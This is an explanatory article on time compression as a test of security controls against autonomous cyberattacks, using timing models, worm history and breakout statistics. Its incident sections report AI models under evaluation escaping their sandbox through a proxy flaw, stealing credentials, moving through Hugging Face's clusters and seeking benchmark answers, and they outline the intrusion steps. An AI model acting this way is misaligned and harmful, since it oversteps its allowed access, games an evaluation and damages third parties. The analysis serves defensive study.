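# Time compression as a test of security controls against autonomous attacks

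## What the test asks of a security control

A security control is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect, limit or undo an attack, such as a password check, a firewall rule, a backup or a team that watches alerts at night. Some controls work with nobody present. Others need a person to notice something and act before the attacker has finished, so the attacker's speed matters as much as their skill. Time compression means that an attack takes less time, which leaves defenders less time to act. It became a practical concern once software began to carry out intrusions that used to need a human operator, because a control that used to be fast enough can then fail even though it hasn't changed.

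### One intrusion, from foothold to theft

In July 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark named ExploitGym to measure how well the models could turn software flaws into working attacks. The models escaped their test environment through an unknown flaw in the proxy that fetched software packages for them, and searched for the benchmark's answers. No human directed them, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls this the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack.

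The agent got in through servers that process datasets. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), one data file caused a server to return the contents of its local files, including secrets and access tokens. A template in a dataset's configuration then caused the server to run the agent's code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agent then gained higher privileges on the underlying machine, collected credentials for the company's cloud and clusters, and moved into several other internal clusters over a weekend. It eventually reached five datasets whose names and files pointed to benchmark challenges and solutions.

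An attack chain is an ordered series of steps from first entry to the final goal. Criminals who encrypt company networks for ransom follow much the same one. MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, explains the middle of it on Windows networks in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). When someone logs on to a machine remotely, the machine often keeps a hash of the password (a scrambled form of it) in memory, and many systems accept the hash in place of the password. A technician who logs on remotely with an administrator's account to help a colleague can therefore leave a hash on the colleague's computer that gives access to the whole network. An intruder already on that computer only has to copy it.

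A person should step in somewhere along the chain. In most large organisations the first to do so is the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches alerts and begins the response. Under GitLab's *Security Operations On-Call Guide*, for example, an engineer in whichever region is in daylight responds first to weekday alerts, and a separate rota covers weekends. Weekend response was the weak point at Hugging Face. The agent entered production on Saturday 11 July and the company cut its access on Monday 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. After a debrief with the company, the training organisation SANS reported that alerts fired over the weekend but at the wrong severity, and that nobody on call was paged.

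### Detection, response and containment

Detection time runs from the attacker's first detectable action to an alert. Response time runs from the alert to containment, when the attacker can no longer advance, for example because someone has isolated a machine or disabled an account. The time that alerts sat unread at Hugging Face therefore counts as response time, because the software had already raised them and the delay was in getting a person to look. Hugging Face addressed this delay by changing its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

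Containment is a stricter end point for response time than it may sound. MalwareTech describes teams that wipe the machine an alert came from when the intruder has already moved to the next one, using stolen credentials that still work. In such a case the response time is still running, even if the ticket has been closed. It also keeps running after the SOC declares an incident, because in many organisations other departments must still agree on what to shut down.

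On the attacker's side, the most often measured interval is breakout time, the time from the first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. The security company CrowdStrike publishes yearly averages. At breakout, an attacker has usually not yet stolen or encrypted anything important, so a defender who misses it may still limit the damage, though containment takes more work with every machine and credential the attacker gains.

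### What changes when nobody is at the keyboard

An autonomous attack is one in which software chooses and carries out successive steps without waiting for a human operator. The Morris worm spread unattended in 1988, and in 2003 the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. These worms repeat a fixed routine, however. In a targeted intrusion, someone has to decide which credential to try and which machine to go to next, and according to MalwareTech, human operators still do most of that by hand. MalwareTech also doubts that automating these decisions requires AI, arguing that on most networks they are simple enough for an ordinary script, which attackers have not bothered to write because they already succeed often enough. If that is right, the definition is better without any mention of AI, because what matters to a defender is that the next step does not wait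 for a person, whether a language model or a simple script picks it.

Time compression first removes the pauses between an attacker's steps. A human intruder stops to read the output of a command, think, consult a colleague or take a break. These pauses partly served as a security control, though nobody designed them as one. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem, points out in a piece for SANS that an attacker which never deliberates does not stop between phases or tire of failed attempts, and that most response playbooks are written as if it will. The security vendor Rapid7 likewise observes that many detection workflows are built on the assumption that some time will pass between reconnaissance and exploitation, and between exploitation and movement through the network.

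The test also removes the assumption that an attacker keeps working hours. The first action that Hugging Face could recover dates from 02:28 UTC on a Thursday, and the last from the following Monday afternoon. The agent entered production over the weekend, though nothing in the published record suggests that it chose that timing. Because it did not stop for the weekend, defenders could by chance have the most work when the fewest of them were on duty.

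Software can also copy itself. Hugging Face found many thousands of actions spread over a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written before the incident, said that full automation would remove the bottleneck of human involvement and likely lead to attacks at much greater scale. It also said that no general-purpose AI system had yet been reported to carry out a real attack from end to end, but the July incident made that statement out of date.

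This does not mean the attacker was skilled. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. According to the post-mortem, as summarised in iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, the agents kept repeating steps that had already succeeded, probably because parallel copies lost track of one another. They also left their encryption keys behind, and obtained partial answers to a different benchmark from the one they were taking. A human intruder who made this many mistakes would probably have given up or been caught early. The mistakes hindered the agents much less because they could replace failed attempts with so little effort.

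### Speed, scale and persistence

The usual phrase, "machine speed", conflates three properties that strain a control in different ways. Speed is how quickly one attack chain runs, scale is how many attempts run at once, and persistence is how long the attempts continue.

A login system that locks an account for fifteen minutes after ten wrong passwords holds up against a fast attacker, but may fail against one that targets many accounts or keeps guessing for a long time. A program that can try a thousand passwords a second gains nothing from its speed, because it still gets at most forty guesses an hour on each account. Across ten thousand accounts, however, that limit allows 400,000 guesses an hour, and some of those accounts will have weak passwords. Over a month, it allows 28,800 guesses on a single account.

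An analyst on call has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. An attack that finishes before the analyst opens the alert defeats this control. A week-long attack gives the analyst more chances to notice it, so persistence alone can favour the defence. Scale hurts the analyst indirectly, because a hundred simultaneous alerts divide the analyst's attention and lengthen the response to each, even if every intrusion behind them is slow. In a passage Forlini quotes, Hugging Face listed "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" among the effects of AI agents, along with the number of paths an attacker can test and the rate at which it replaces failed ones.

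The July intrusion was not especially fast from end to end. The agent spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to the company's timeline as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. A determined human team might have covered the same ground in a similar time. Individual actions were quick, but their number and their continuation through the weekend stand out more. Hugging Face described speed, breadth and persistence in its first statement, which said that the tooling lowers the cost of a "broad, patient, multi-stage campaign" and operates at machine speed.

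Published work does not always separate speed from scale. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of the security of such agents and of the environments used to test them, treats "speed and scale asymmetry" as one item. Siddik usefully classes this asymmetry as a property of tempo that can make any step of an attack worse, rather than as a step itself. Siddik also finds no common measure of how fast attack and defence move relative to each other, so claims that one side has pulled ahead are poorly supported for now.

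### The question, and what it leaves out

The test is whether a security control would still stop or limit an attack that ran without human pauses, or whether it depends on a person acting in time.

A racing control works only if a person acts before the attacker finishes. The on-call page at Hugging Face is an example, because it works only if detection and response together take less time than the attack. A blocking control prevents an action until some condition is met, however long that takes. Blocking controls can involve people, so human involvement alone doesn't determine the result of the test. Suppose a company lets nobody delete its backups until two named employees have agreed. If those employees take all night to respond, the attacker has to wait and the backups remain intact.

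The words "or limit" matter too. A credential that opens only one cluster will not stop an intruder who steals it, but it limits what they can reach with it, no matter when or how fast they act.

Practitioners raised versions of this question in 2026. After the July incident, Rapid7 urged security teams to revisit "assumptions built around human pacing". *Assume autonomy*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, argued that established security models assume there is time to validate, escalate and decide. Neither gives a procedure for finding which controls depend on this assumption.

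A control can pass the test and still be worthless, because the test doesn't measure whether an attacker can get round the control in ways unrelated to time. OpenAI's test environment was supposed to keep the models off the open internet with no guard watching, so it passes because it didn't depend on human timing. It failed anyway because the one permitted route out had a flaw. The login checks at Hugging Face are a similar case. The agent never had to defeat an authentication control, as the identity-security vendor Delinea argues in *Every credential was a read*, because it read valid credentials and used them. Those credentials would also have worked for a faster or slower agent.

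The test also does not depend on autonomous attacks being common. Two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, MalwareTech still called AI-automated attacks extremely rare and thought that human intruders were already too fast for most response teams. This is a reason to doubt some of the marketing around machine speed, but the test is still worth applying because a control that is too slow to stop a fast human will also fail against software that works without pausing.

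### A loose label

"Time compression" has no settled meaning in the field. A blog post, *Attack window compression* (2025), uses it for falling breakout times and a shorter time to impact. SC Media describes a "compression of time" that affects patching, where time is counted from when a flaw becomes public, even if no intruder is inside yet. Akamai, which sells network security, uses the phrase "attack timeline compression". *Hunting Compressed Kill Chains*, by abcbyd, uses a narrower meaning that is closer to the test, in which an attack goes through the familiar phases in the familiar order without pausing for decisions between them.

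*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, May 2026) gives the broadest definition, describing attack compression as a "reduction of attacker time, skill, cost, or coordination effort" needed for one or more steps of an intrusion. This breadth suits Koch's purpose of forecasting how AI agents change the economics of crime. A small manufacturer that was never worth a week of a skilled criminal's time may be worth an afternoon of cheap computing. But the definition is too broad for testing a control, because only a reduction in attacker time leaves the responder less time to act. An AI service that lets a novice run an intrusion at an expert's pace reduces the skill required, so it counts fully as compression under Koch's definition, yet the responder has as much time as before. There may be more such intrusions to respond to, which is a problem of scale.

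## The race as an inequality

The strength of a bank vault is a length of time, namely how long a burglar with a given cutting torch would need to get through the metal. In 1999 the security writer Winn Schwartau proposed the same unit for computer networks. His time-based security compares three times. P, for protection, is how long the defences hold an attacker up. D and R correspond to detection time and response time. A system is secure, in this sense, if

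P > D + R

P is the time an attacker takes to get from the first detectable action to the goal. It depends on the attacker as well as the defences, which is why a vault's rating has to specify the torch used against it.

### Exposure when P is close to zero

Schwartau's main example is a jewellery store with a plate-glass window. One blow with a hammer breaks the glass, so P is zero. The store's sensors detect the break within a second. The alarm takes 20 seconds to call the police, who take 20 seconds to check the call and 20 more to send a car. The car takes one to four minutes to arrive. With the quickest response, D + R is 121 seconds, and the robbers plan for this by allowing themselves two minutes.

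The inequality can't hold when P is zero. D + R is then the exposure, the time the robbers have the store to themselves, and the owner has to ask how much jewellery someone can carry off in two minutes. Schwartau recommends setting P to zero for networks too, because nobody can measure how long a firewall will hold against an undiscovered flaw. In his network example, software detects the intrusion in 10 seconds, a notice reaches the staff in two minutes, someone takes five minutes to get to a keyboard, and the fix takes two more, for a total exposure of 9 minutes 10 seconds. He admits that these figures are optimistic for his audiences and mentions notification times as long as 64 hours, the gap between five o'clock on Friday and nine on Monday.

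Compression lets an intruder do more during the exposure without changing its length. An organisation that decided it could survive nine minutes of free access was judging by how much a person could steal or break in that time. It has to reassess this for a faster attacker, even if its own staff respond as quickly as before.

Setting P to zero is cautious, but it hides the effect of compression, since a P of zero cannot shrink. Finding out how much speed-up a control can withstand requires estimating P from the steps of the attack. Schwartau's *Time Based Security* has a chapter on "sequential" time-based security, but a reviewer on the Attrition site found the chapter far too short and thought the book as a whole lacked a practical method for a working network.

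### Barriers, guards and the critical detection point

Engineers who protect buildings have worked with the same race for decades, and they do estimate the steps. The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* describes a "time race" that begins when an intruder trips a sensor. Barriers are there to lengthen the intruder's side of it. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), the US military's design criteria for electronic security systems, gives a worked example with a nominal total of 8 minutes 39 seconds. The middle of each range in the example, plus one minute to cross open ground, reproduces that total:

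| Obstacle | Time to pass it | Time left when the intruder starts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter fence | 9 s | 8 min 39 s |
| Open ground | 1 min | 8 min 30 s |
| Building door | 1 min 30 s | 7 min 30 s |
| Hardened inner door | 3 min | 6 min |
| Work inside the room | 3 min | 3 min |

Suppose the guards need five minutes to arrive. If an alarm sounds when the intruder starts on the inner door, they have six minutes, which is enough. If the first alarm comes from a motion sensor inside the room, they have only three and arrive too late. The inner door is the critical detection point, the last point at which an alarm still leaves enough time to respond.

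"Timely detection", a term from nuclear security, is the chance of noticing an intruder at or before the critical detection point. Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007), in *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, prefer this measure because neither delay nor detection is a good measure alone. Delay before detection has no value, they explain, because it gives the guards no extra time, so strong walls achieve little if nobody knows that someone is cutting through them. Even a reliable alarm is of little use if it sounds when the intruder is nearly done.

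The IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021), from the UN's nuclear agency, gives the formula. If the sensors that still leave enough time detect an intruder with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Suppose the fence, the building door and the inner door each have a sensor that detects 70% of intruders. If all three detections are timely, the guards interrupt 97% of attempts. An intruder who works more than 1.2 times as fast passes the inner door's sensor with less than five minutes left, so only two sensors count and the figure falls to 91%. Above 1.5 times the original speed, only one sensor counts and the figure is 70%. Above about 1.7 times, none counts and it is zero. The sensors, doors and guards are the same in every case, but compression moves the critical detection point back towards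 the fence and then off the site.

The formula also treats the sensors as independent. That is a fair approximation for sensors on a fence and a door, but on a network, an intruder who disables one logging service may stop several detectors from working at once.

### A game of checks and resets

On 17 February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa to Rome told ground control that he had hijacked the plane and was taking it to Geneva. It landed at 6:02 a.m. without an escort from the Swiss Air Force, which did not operate at weekends or before 8 a.m. on weekdays. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) opens with this case because it separates D from R. The hijacker announced himself, so detection was very quick, but the response was so slow that the early warning was useless. The unread weekend alerts at Hugging Face were a similar failure.

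Farhang and Grossklags then use the three times in a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of one system. The attacker launches an attack every T units of time, and the defender checks the system every K units. Attacks, checks and resets all have a cost. An attack takes time p to succeed, a check takes time d to discover it, and a reset takes time r to work. They assume that a check finds nothing if it begins while an attack is still in progress, and they call this assumption pessimistic.

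Their main result is that the best investment depends on how often the defender checks. If checks are frequent (K is at most T − p − d − r), the defender controls the system for this share of the time:

(T − K/2 − d − r) / T

Protection time has dropped out of the expression, so the defender gains by detecting and reacting faster. If checks are rare (K is at least T + p + d + r), the share is

(T/2 + p) / K

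and now d and r have dropped out, so only a longer protection time helps. Between these ranges all three matter. In a numerical example with p = 3, d = 10 and r = 1, neither side can do better by changing its schedule once the attacker attacks every 14.9 units and the defender checks every 28.9. That is exactly where the rare-check range begins, and the formula gives the defender control for only 36% of the time.

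The game is a better guide to recovery than to the race, because its defender can only take the system back after an attack, whereas a racing control is supposed to interrupt one. For a defender who checks often, p drops out because the model assumes that an attack can't be stopped midway. This result therefore doesn't show that frequent checks make a defender safe from compression.

It also had little data to draw on. Farhang and Grossklags examined 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in a public database and found exact discovery times for 150 and exact data theft times for five. Four of those five also had exact discovery times, and in all four the thieves finished before anyone noticed.

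### Adding compression

Let step i of an attack chain take aᵢ minutes at a human operator's pace, and let cᵢ be its compression factor, so that the automated step takes aᵢ/cᵢ. A racing control then holds only if

a₁/c₁ + a₂/c₂ + … + aₙ/cₙ > D + R

Each step needs its own factor because automation speeds up some steps much more than others. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) looks for the bottlenecks in attack chains, using the security company Mandiant's records of real intrusions and experts' estimates of the time, effort and knowledge each phase takes. Only the time belongs in the inequality, because a phase that needs rare knowledge may still be quick. The factors are mostly guesses for now, since Siddik found no human-paced baseline to measure them against.

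The following figures are illustrative. Detection and response together take 120 minutes, from the first detectable action to containment.

| Step | Human pace (min) | Tenfold throughout (min) | Tenfold except credentials (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore the first machine | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Obtain an administrator's credentials | 90 | 9 | 90 |
| Move to other machines | 120 | 12 | 12 |
| Find and gather the data | 90 | 9 | 9 |
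| Copy the data out | 120 | 12 | 12 |
| Whole attack | 480 | 48 | 129 |
| Defender's margin | 360 | −72 | 9 |

A human operator takes 480 minutes to complete the attack and the defender takes 120 minutes to respond, so the defender has six hours to spare. If every step of the attack speeds up equally, the break-even compression is 480/120 = 4. At tenfold speed the attack takes 48 minutes and finishes 72 minutes before the defender's response.

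The critical detection point moves earlier as the attack speeds up. To lose, the attacker must do something detectable at least 120 minutes before finishing. At human pace, any detectable action up to minute 360, when the copying starts, is early enough. At double speed, the limit is minute 120, three-quarters of the way through the third step. At fourfold speed, even a detectable action at the start only produces a tie.

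Defenders can automate too, and dividing D + R by the same factor restores the original ratio. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as a queue waiting for patches. When attack and defence both become four times as fast, the expected size of the queue stays at about 42% on the paper's scale. If only the attack speeds up, it rises to about 81%. But successful exploits still rise fourfold when both speed up, from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time, and they reach 13.23 when only the attack does.

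### Steps the attacker cannot hurry

An intruder can copy an administrator's password hash from a machine's memory only if an administrator has logged on to that machine. If none has, the intruder must wait, and faster software doesn't shorten the wait. If this wait accounts for the 90-minute credential step in the example, tenfold speed shortens only the other four steps, from 390 minutes to 39. The attack then takes 129 minutes, and the defender wins by nine minutes.

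Solving 90 + 390/c = 120 gives the break-even factor for the other steps, c = 13. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, gives the standard formula and an example in which making a fifth of a job ten times faster speeds up the whole by only 22%. In the 480-minute attack, making four steps ten times faster makes the whole chain 3.7 times as fast. Even if those steps took no time, the chain would be only 5.3 times as fast.

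An unavoidable wait also increases the effect of each minute the defender saves. If the defender cuts D + R from 120 minutes to 110, the attacker's break-even speedup on the other steps rises from 13 to 19.5. At 100 minutes it is 39. At 90 minutes no speedup is enough, because the wait alone lasts as long as the defender needs. If the attacker could speed up the wait as much as the other steps, the same 30-minute saving would raise the uniform break-even only from 4 to 5.3.

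Such a wait is not fully dependable, because an intruder who can't shorten it by working faster can still shorten it by watching more machines. If administrators log on to any one machine at random, every 90 minutes on average, an intruder watching ten such machines waits about nine minutes for the first login. The intruder may not have to wait at all if a hash is still in memory from a login that morning. To rely on the 90 minutes, a defender would have to keep administrators' credentials from remaining in memory and prevent an intruder on one machine from quickly spreading to others.

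### When the times vary

Attack and response times vary, so the inequality holds with some probability. In the simplest model, both times are exponentially distributed, so each side has a constant chance of finishing in the next minute, however long it has been running. The defender's chance of finishing first is then the attack's mean time divided by the sum of the two means. If the attack averages 120 minutes and detection and response together average 60, the defender finishes first 120/180 of the time, or 2/3. If compression cuts the attack's mean to 12 minutes, the chance falls to 12/72, or 1/6.

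Comparing the averages alone would have predicted a certain win in the first case and a certain loss in the second. The probabilities are more realistic in that respect, but they depend heavily on the exponential assumption. The same averages with other assumptions give these chances of a defender's win:

| Assumption | Attack averages 120 min | Attack averages 12 min |
|---|---|---|
| Both times exponential | 67% | 17% |
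| Attack made of five equal exponential steps | 81% | 18% |
| Exponential attack, defence always takes 60 min | 61% | 0.7% |

The second row matters because an attack that has run for an hour has usually completed some of its steps, whereas in an exponential model it is no closer to finishing. Splitting the attack into steps makes very short attacks rarer, which helps the defender at human speed but makes little difference at tenfold speed. The last row is more worrying because the 1/6 chance against the fast attack depends on very quick responses. An exponential response time with a mean of an hour is under five minutes in 8% of cases and under twelve in 18%. If a person has to read the alert, find out what it means and get permission to act, few responses will be that quick, and the real chance is probably much closer to zero.

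*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* avoids part of this problem by separating detection time, which it treats as random, from a fixed delay before containment. In its example, harm comes after 50 seconds on average and detection after 10. The defender prevents the harm 83% of the time if containment is immediate and 46% if it comes 30 seconds after detection. Instant detection would raise the second figure only to 55%, so faster alerts achieve little for an organisation that is slow to act on them.

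Measured data gives more reason for doubt, although none of it concerns how long an attack chain takes. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) notes that times between intrusions are often assumed to be exponential. *Empirical analysis and statistical modeling of attack processes based on honeypots* (2007) found that an exponential distribution did not fit the intervals between attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract intruders. A mixture with a Pareto distribution, which allows for occasional very long gaps, fitted well. On the defender's side, *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) analysed 60,767 incidents at one large organisation and found that a few took orders of magnitude more effort than the rest. Effort is not the same as elapsed time, but if response times are distributed similarly,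 very few incidents will have a response time close to the average.

### Where the premises fail

The clock in the inequality starts at the first detectable action, which the worked example places at the beginning of the attack. If the first two steps leave no trace that would raise an alert, the defender's clock starts 150 minutes into the human-paced attack. The remaining 330 minutes give a break-even of 2.75 instead of 4. The defender loses more in the version with the unavoidable wait, because the 90 minutes pass before detection and, by the rule of Whitehead and colleagues, do not help the defender. At tenfold speed the last three steps take 33 minutes, and a defender who seemed to win by nine minutes loses by 87. An intruder using valid credentials, as the agent at Hugging Face did, can easily complete the early steps without raising an alert.

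Adding up the steps also assumes that they run one after another. *Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms* (2022) instead lets the attacker start any number of different steps at the same time. The duration then depends on the longest sequence of steps that must wait for each other. If the intruder in the example gathers data while still moving to other machines, the 90-minute step runs entirely within the 120-minute one and the chain takes 390 minutes. The break-even falls to 3.25 without any single step getting faster. Such overlap is probably normal for software that can copy itself, so a sum of step times should count as an upper estimate of the attack's length.

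Treating the finish as all-or-nothing is a further simplification, because an attacker copying files has some of them before the last one arrives. At a compression factor of 3.5, the example attack takes 137 minutes and the defender contains it 17 minutes before it would finish, but copying began at minute 103, so half the data is already gone. The break-even factor is 3 for a defender who wants to lose no data, and at a factor of 4 all of it is lost. For theft, the finish should therefore be set at the first loss the organisation could not accept, which comes before the end of the chain.

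Because harm accumulates gradually, a response can also be worthwhile after the defender has lost the race. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a game in which the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker reacts. One calculation compares a fixed repair speed with one that the defender can raise at a cost. With the adjustable speed, the average compromise shortens from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's units of time, and the defender's total cost falls from 6.57 to 4.10. The paper attributes the improvement to shorter compromises, since the probability of compromise stayed the same.

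Finally, D changes with the attacker's speed. A faster attack can be easier to detect, since a burst of failed logins may set off an alert that slower guessing would avoid. If running the example attack ten times faster cut D + R from 120 minutes to 45, the defender would win by three minutes. The probability formulas also miss this effect because they assume that the attack's duration and the time to detect it are independent.

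An attacker can also change pace partway through. Whitehead and colleagues describe intruders who either rush and ignore the alarms or avoid the alarms and take their time. An attacker can combine the two by avoiding alarms until the critical detection point and then rushing, since any later alarm comes too late to matter. Suppose the defender in the example gets D + R down to 40 minutes, fast enough to beat the 48-minute attack. The attacker then only has to avoid notice during the first eight minutes' worth of work. It can spread that work over a week, because the defender's 40 minutes have not started, and do the rest at full speed.

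## How fast attacks run, and what the figures measure

Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another over a network, were the first attacks to spread faster than people could respond. The Morris worm of 1988 reached about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours, according to MalwareTech, so administrators still had some time to respond as it spread. When SQL Slammer spread fifteen years later, they had almost no time.

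### Worms and the deadline for containing them

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. Code Red, which infected over 359,000 machines in July 2001, took about 37 minutes to double, roughly 260 times as long. Much of the difference arose because Code Red had to wait for an answer from each address it tried and Slammer did not.

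Many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. The blocking relieved congested networks but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable machine. In the worm's early phase, the number of infected machines grew at a rate of about 130-fold per minute.

WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware worm, spread to between 3 and 16 million computers. By MalwareTech's figures, it encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand of them, because someone activated a kill switch in its code. A human response could still limit the damage because that single action stopped the encryption in every copy.

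Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, calculated in 2003 how soon a defence has to act to contain a worm. Their model follows i, the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected:

di/dt = βi(1 − i), where β = rN/2³²

Here r is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² is the number of addresses the worm picks from at random. With values based on Code Red (r = 10 and N = 360,000), β is about 0.00084 per second. Early in the outbreak, an infected machine takes 1/β, or about 20 minutes, to find its next victim.

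The defence's reaction time covers detection, spreading the news and switching on the block, so it corresponds to D + R. Moore and colleagues compare two ways of blocking the worm. Refusing all traffic from machines known to carry it works only if the reaction takes less than 20 minutes, because a machine that stays unblocked for longer infects, on average, at least one more. Refusing any message that contains the worm's code allows a reaction time of two hours, because the first infection provides what the defence needs to block all the later ones. The study counts a worm as contained if it infects at most 1% of vulnerable machines in a day, with 95% certainty.

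Both deadlines are roughly inversely proportional to the worm's speed. At 1,000 tries per second, a hundred times the Code Red figure, filtering has to start within about two minutes. Slammer was even faster, and at its early growth rate it would have spread from one machine to 750, or 1% of its known victims, in about 80 seconds. According to the study, administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours during Code Red.

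In the study's more realistic simulations, where only some networks took part in the defence, a fast reaction was not enough to contain a fast worm. Filtering by the 100 largest networks blocked 99.7% of the paths between vulnerable machines. Even when the defence reacted in under a second, a worm making 100 tries per second still infected at least 18% of those machines by spreading along the paths that remained open.

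### What an agent can do that a worm cannot

Slammer sent the same packet to every address, so a machine without the vulnerable Microsoft database software was safe from it, whatever other flaws the machine had. The worm also could not explore a network or decide what was worth stealing. An AI agent chooses each step based on the result of the previous one, so it can continue in a network that nobody described to it in advance.

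A language model needs seconds or minutes to read some output and decide on a step, and in that time the number of machines infected by Slammer could have doubled several times. But speed doesn't help a worm like Slammer against an organisation that has fixed the one flaw it exploits, whereas an agent can look for another way in.

An agent's ability to choose its actions also makes filtering less effective. Filtering gave defenders six times as long to respond as blocking individual machines did, because every copy of the worm carried the same code. Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm changed its code with each infection, filtering would be no more effective than blocking machines one by one. Similarly, an agent that acts differently on each machine probably forces its defender to find and shut off every foothold and stolen credential separately. However, an organisation has to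 close off only its own network, which it can do without the cooperation of a hundred internet providers.

### Breakout times and times to theft

The most quoted current figure is breakout time, which CrowdStrike (2026) measures from initial access until the intruder moves to another system. CrowdStrike reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025 and a fastest time of 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. CrowdStrike describes the 2025 average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes and a compression factor of 1.65 in one year. If the whole attack chain sped up at that rate, a control with a break-even compression of 4 would fail in a little under three years.

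Breakout is only one part of the chain, though, and the average covers a selected group of intrusions. In its announcement, CrowdStrike attributes the findings to its own threat hunters and analysts but does not give the number of intrusions behind the average. The average leaves out intrusions that defenders stopped on the first machine, which have no breakout time, and spying by governments, because it covers only crime. A few slow intrusions can raise an average considerably, so the typical criminal may well break out in less than 29 minutes.

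Palo Alto Networks, another security company, measures a longer interval, from initial compromise to confirmed data theft. Its *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 750 cases from 2025 in which the victim's security operations centre had called for outside help. The median time to theft was two days, but the fastest quarter of intrusions reached theft within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes in 2024.

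The company presents the drop from 285 minutes to 72 for the fastest quarter of intrusions as a fourfold increase in speed. Judging by its other figures, fewer attacks appear to have changed than this implies. In 2024, 19% of intrusions reached theft within an hour and 25% within 285 minutes, so between 19% and 25% did so within 72 minutes. In 2025, 25% did, a rise of at most six percentage points. The quartile moved so far because few intrusions in 2024 took between one and five hours, so a small increase in the number of fast ones was enough to lower it from 285 minutes to 72. The share finishing within an hour, which rose from 19% to 22%, is a better guide to how often a responder now faces a very fast attack.

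These cases mostly leave out intrusions that the victim's own staff contained quickly, because those victims had no reason to call Palo Alto Networks for help. That probably makes attackers look more successful than they are. The effect on measured speed is harder to guess, because victims need outside help both with attacks that finish before anyone reacts and with slow ones that nobody noticed for weeks.

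Microsoft's claim is the most dramatic and the hardest to use. Its *Digital Defense Report* covers July 2025 to June 2026. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reports its finding that AI has cut the time attackers need after entry to find credentials, move between machines and copy data out "from days to minutes". The phrase leaves the exact durations unspecified, as well as when timing starts and ends. A cut from one day to ten minutes would be a compression factor of 144, while a cut from three days to five minutes would be a factor of 864. The report's introduction also uses the phrase for the whole "security cycle", in a passage about both attack and defence, so Microsoft (2026) may have meant it as a general description. The phrase supports the view that attacks are getting faster, but it doesn't provide a number for the inequality.

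### Intrusions by AI agents

None of these statistics separates intrusions run by AI agents from the rest. For those, the evidence consists of individual cases.

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. These figures measure how the work was divided, not how long the attacks took, but they are relevant to speed because an attack may have to wait at each decision left to a person. Unlike the incident responders' cases, this campaign was found by monitoring how the developer's own customers used the model.

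*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, published in September 2026 by Unit 42, the incident response team of Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware attacker who directed several AI agents through a company's network in less than ten hours. That time runs from the breach of a public entry point to the use of the victim's own AI services for further attacks. According to Unit 42, an attack on this scale would normally take several coordinated red teams (professionals hired to attack a network as a test) about two weeks.

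The compression factor depends on whether "two weeks" means calendar time or working time. Fourteen full days are 336 hours, which gives a factor of at least 34. Ten eight-hour working days are 80 hours, which gives a factor of at least 8. Calendar time is the right comparison for the race between attacker and defender, because the defender can also use the nights when a human attacker sleeps. But the two weeks are an estimate of how long people would have needed, and no human team attacked the same network.

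The attack was also not fully autonomous, since a person set the objectives and made the consequential decisions, while the agents chose and carried out the steps in between. Part of the evidence that AI was used is the attacker's own statement during ransom negotiations, when the attacker had a reason to sound formidable. Unit 42 also found notes that the agents had left for one another, and scripts that it judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. One control, the rules protecting the company's code from unapproved changes, blocked an attempt to plant a backdoor and would have done so at any attack speed.

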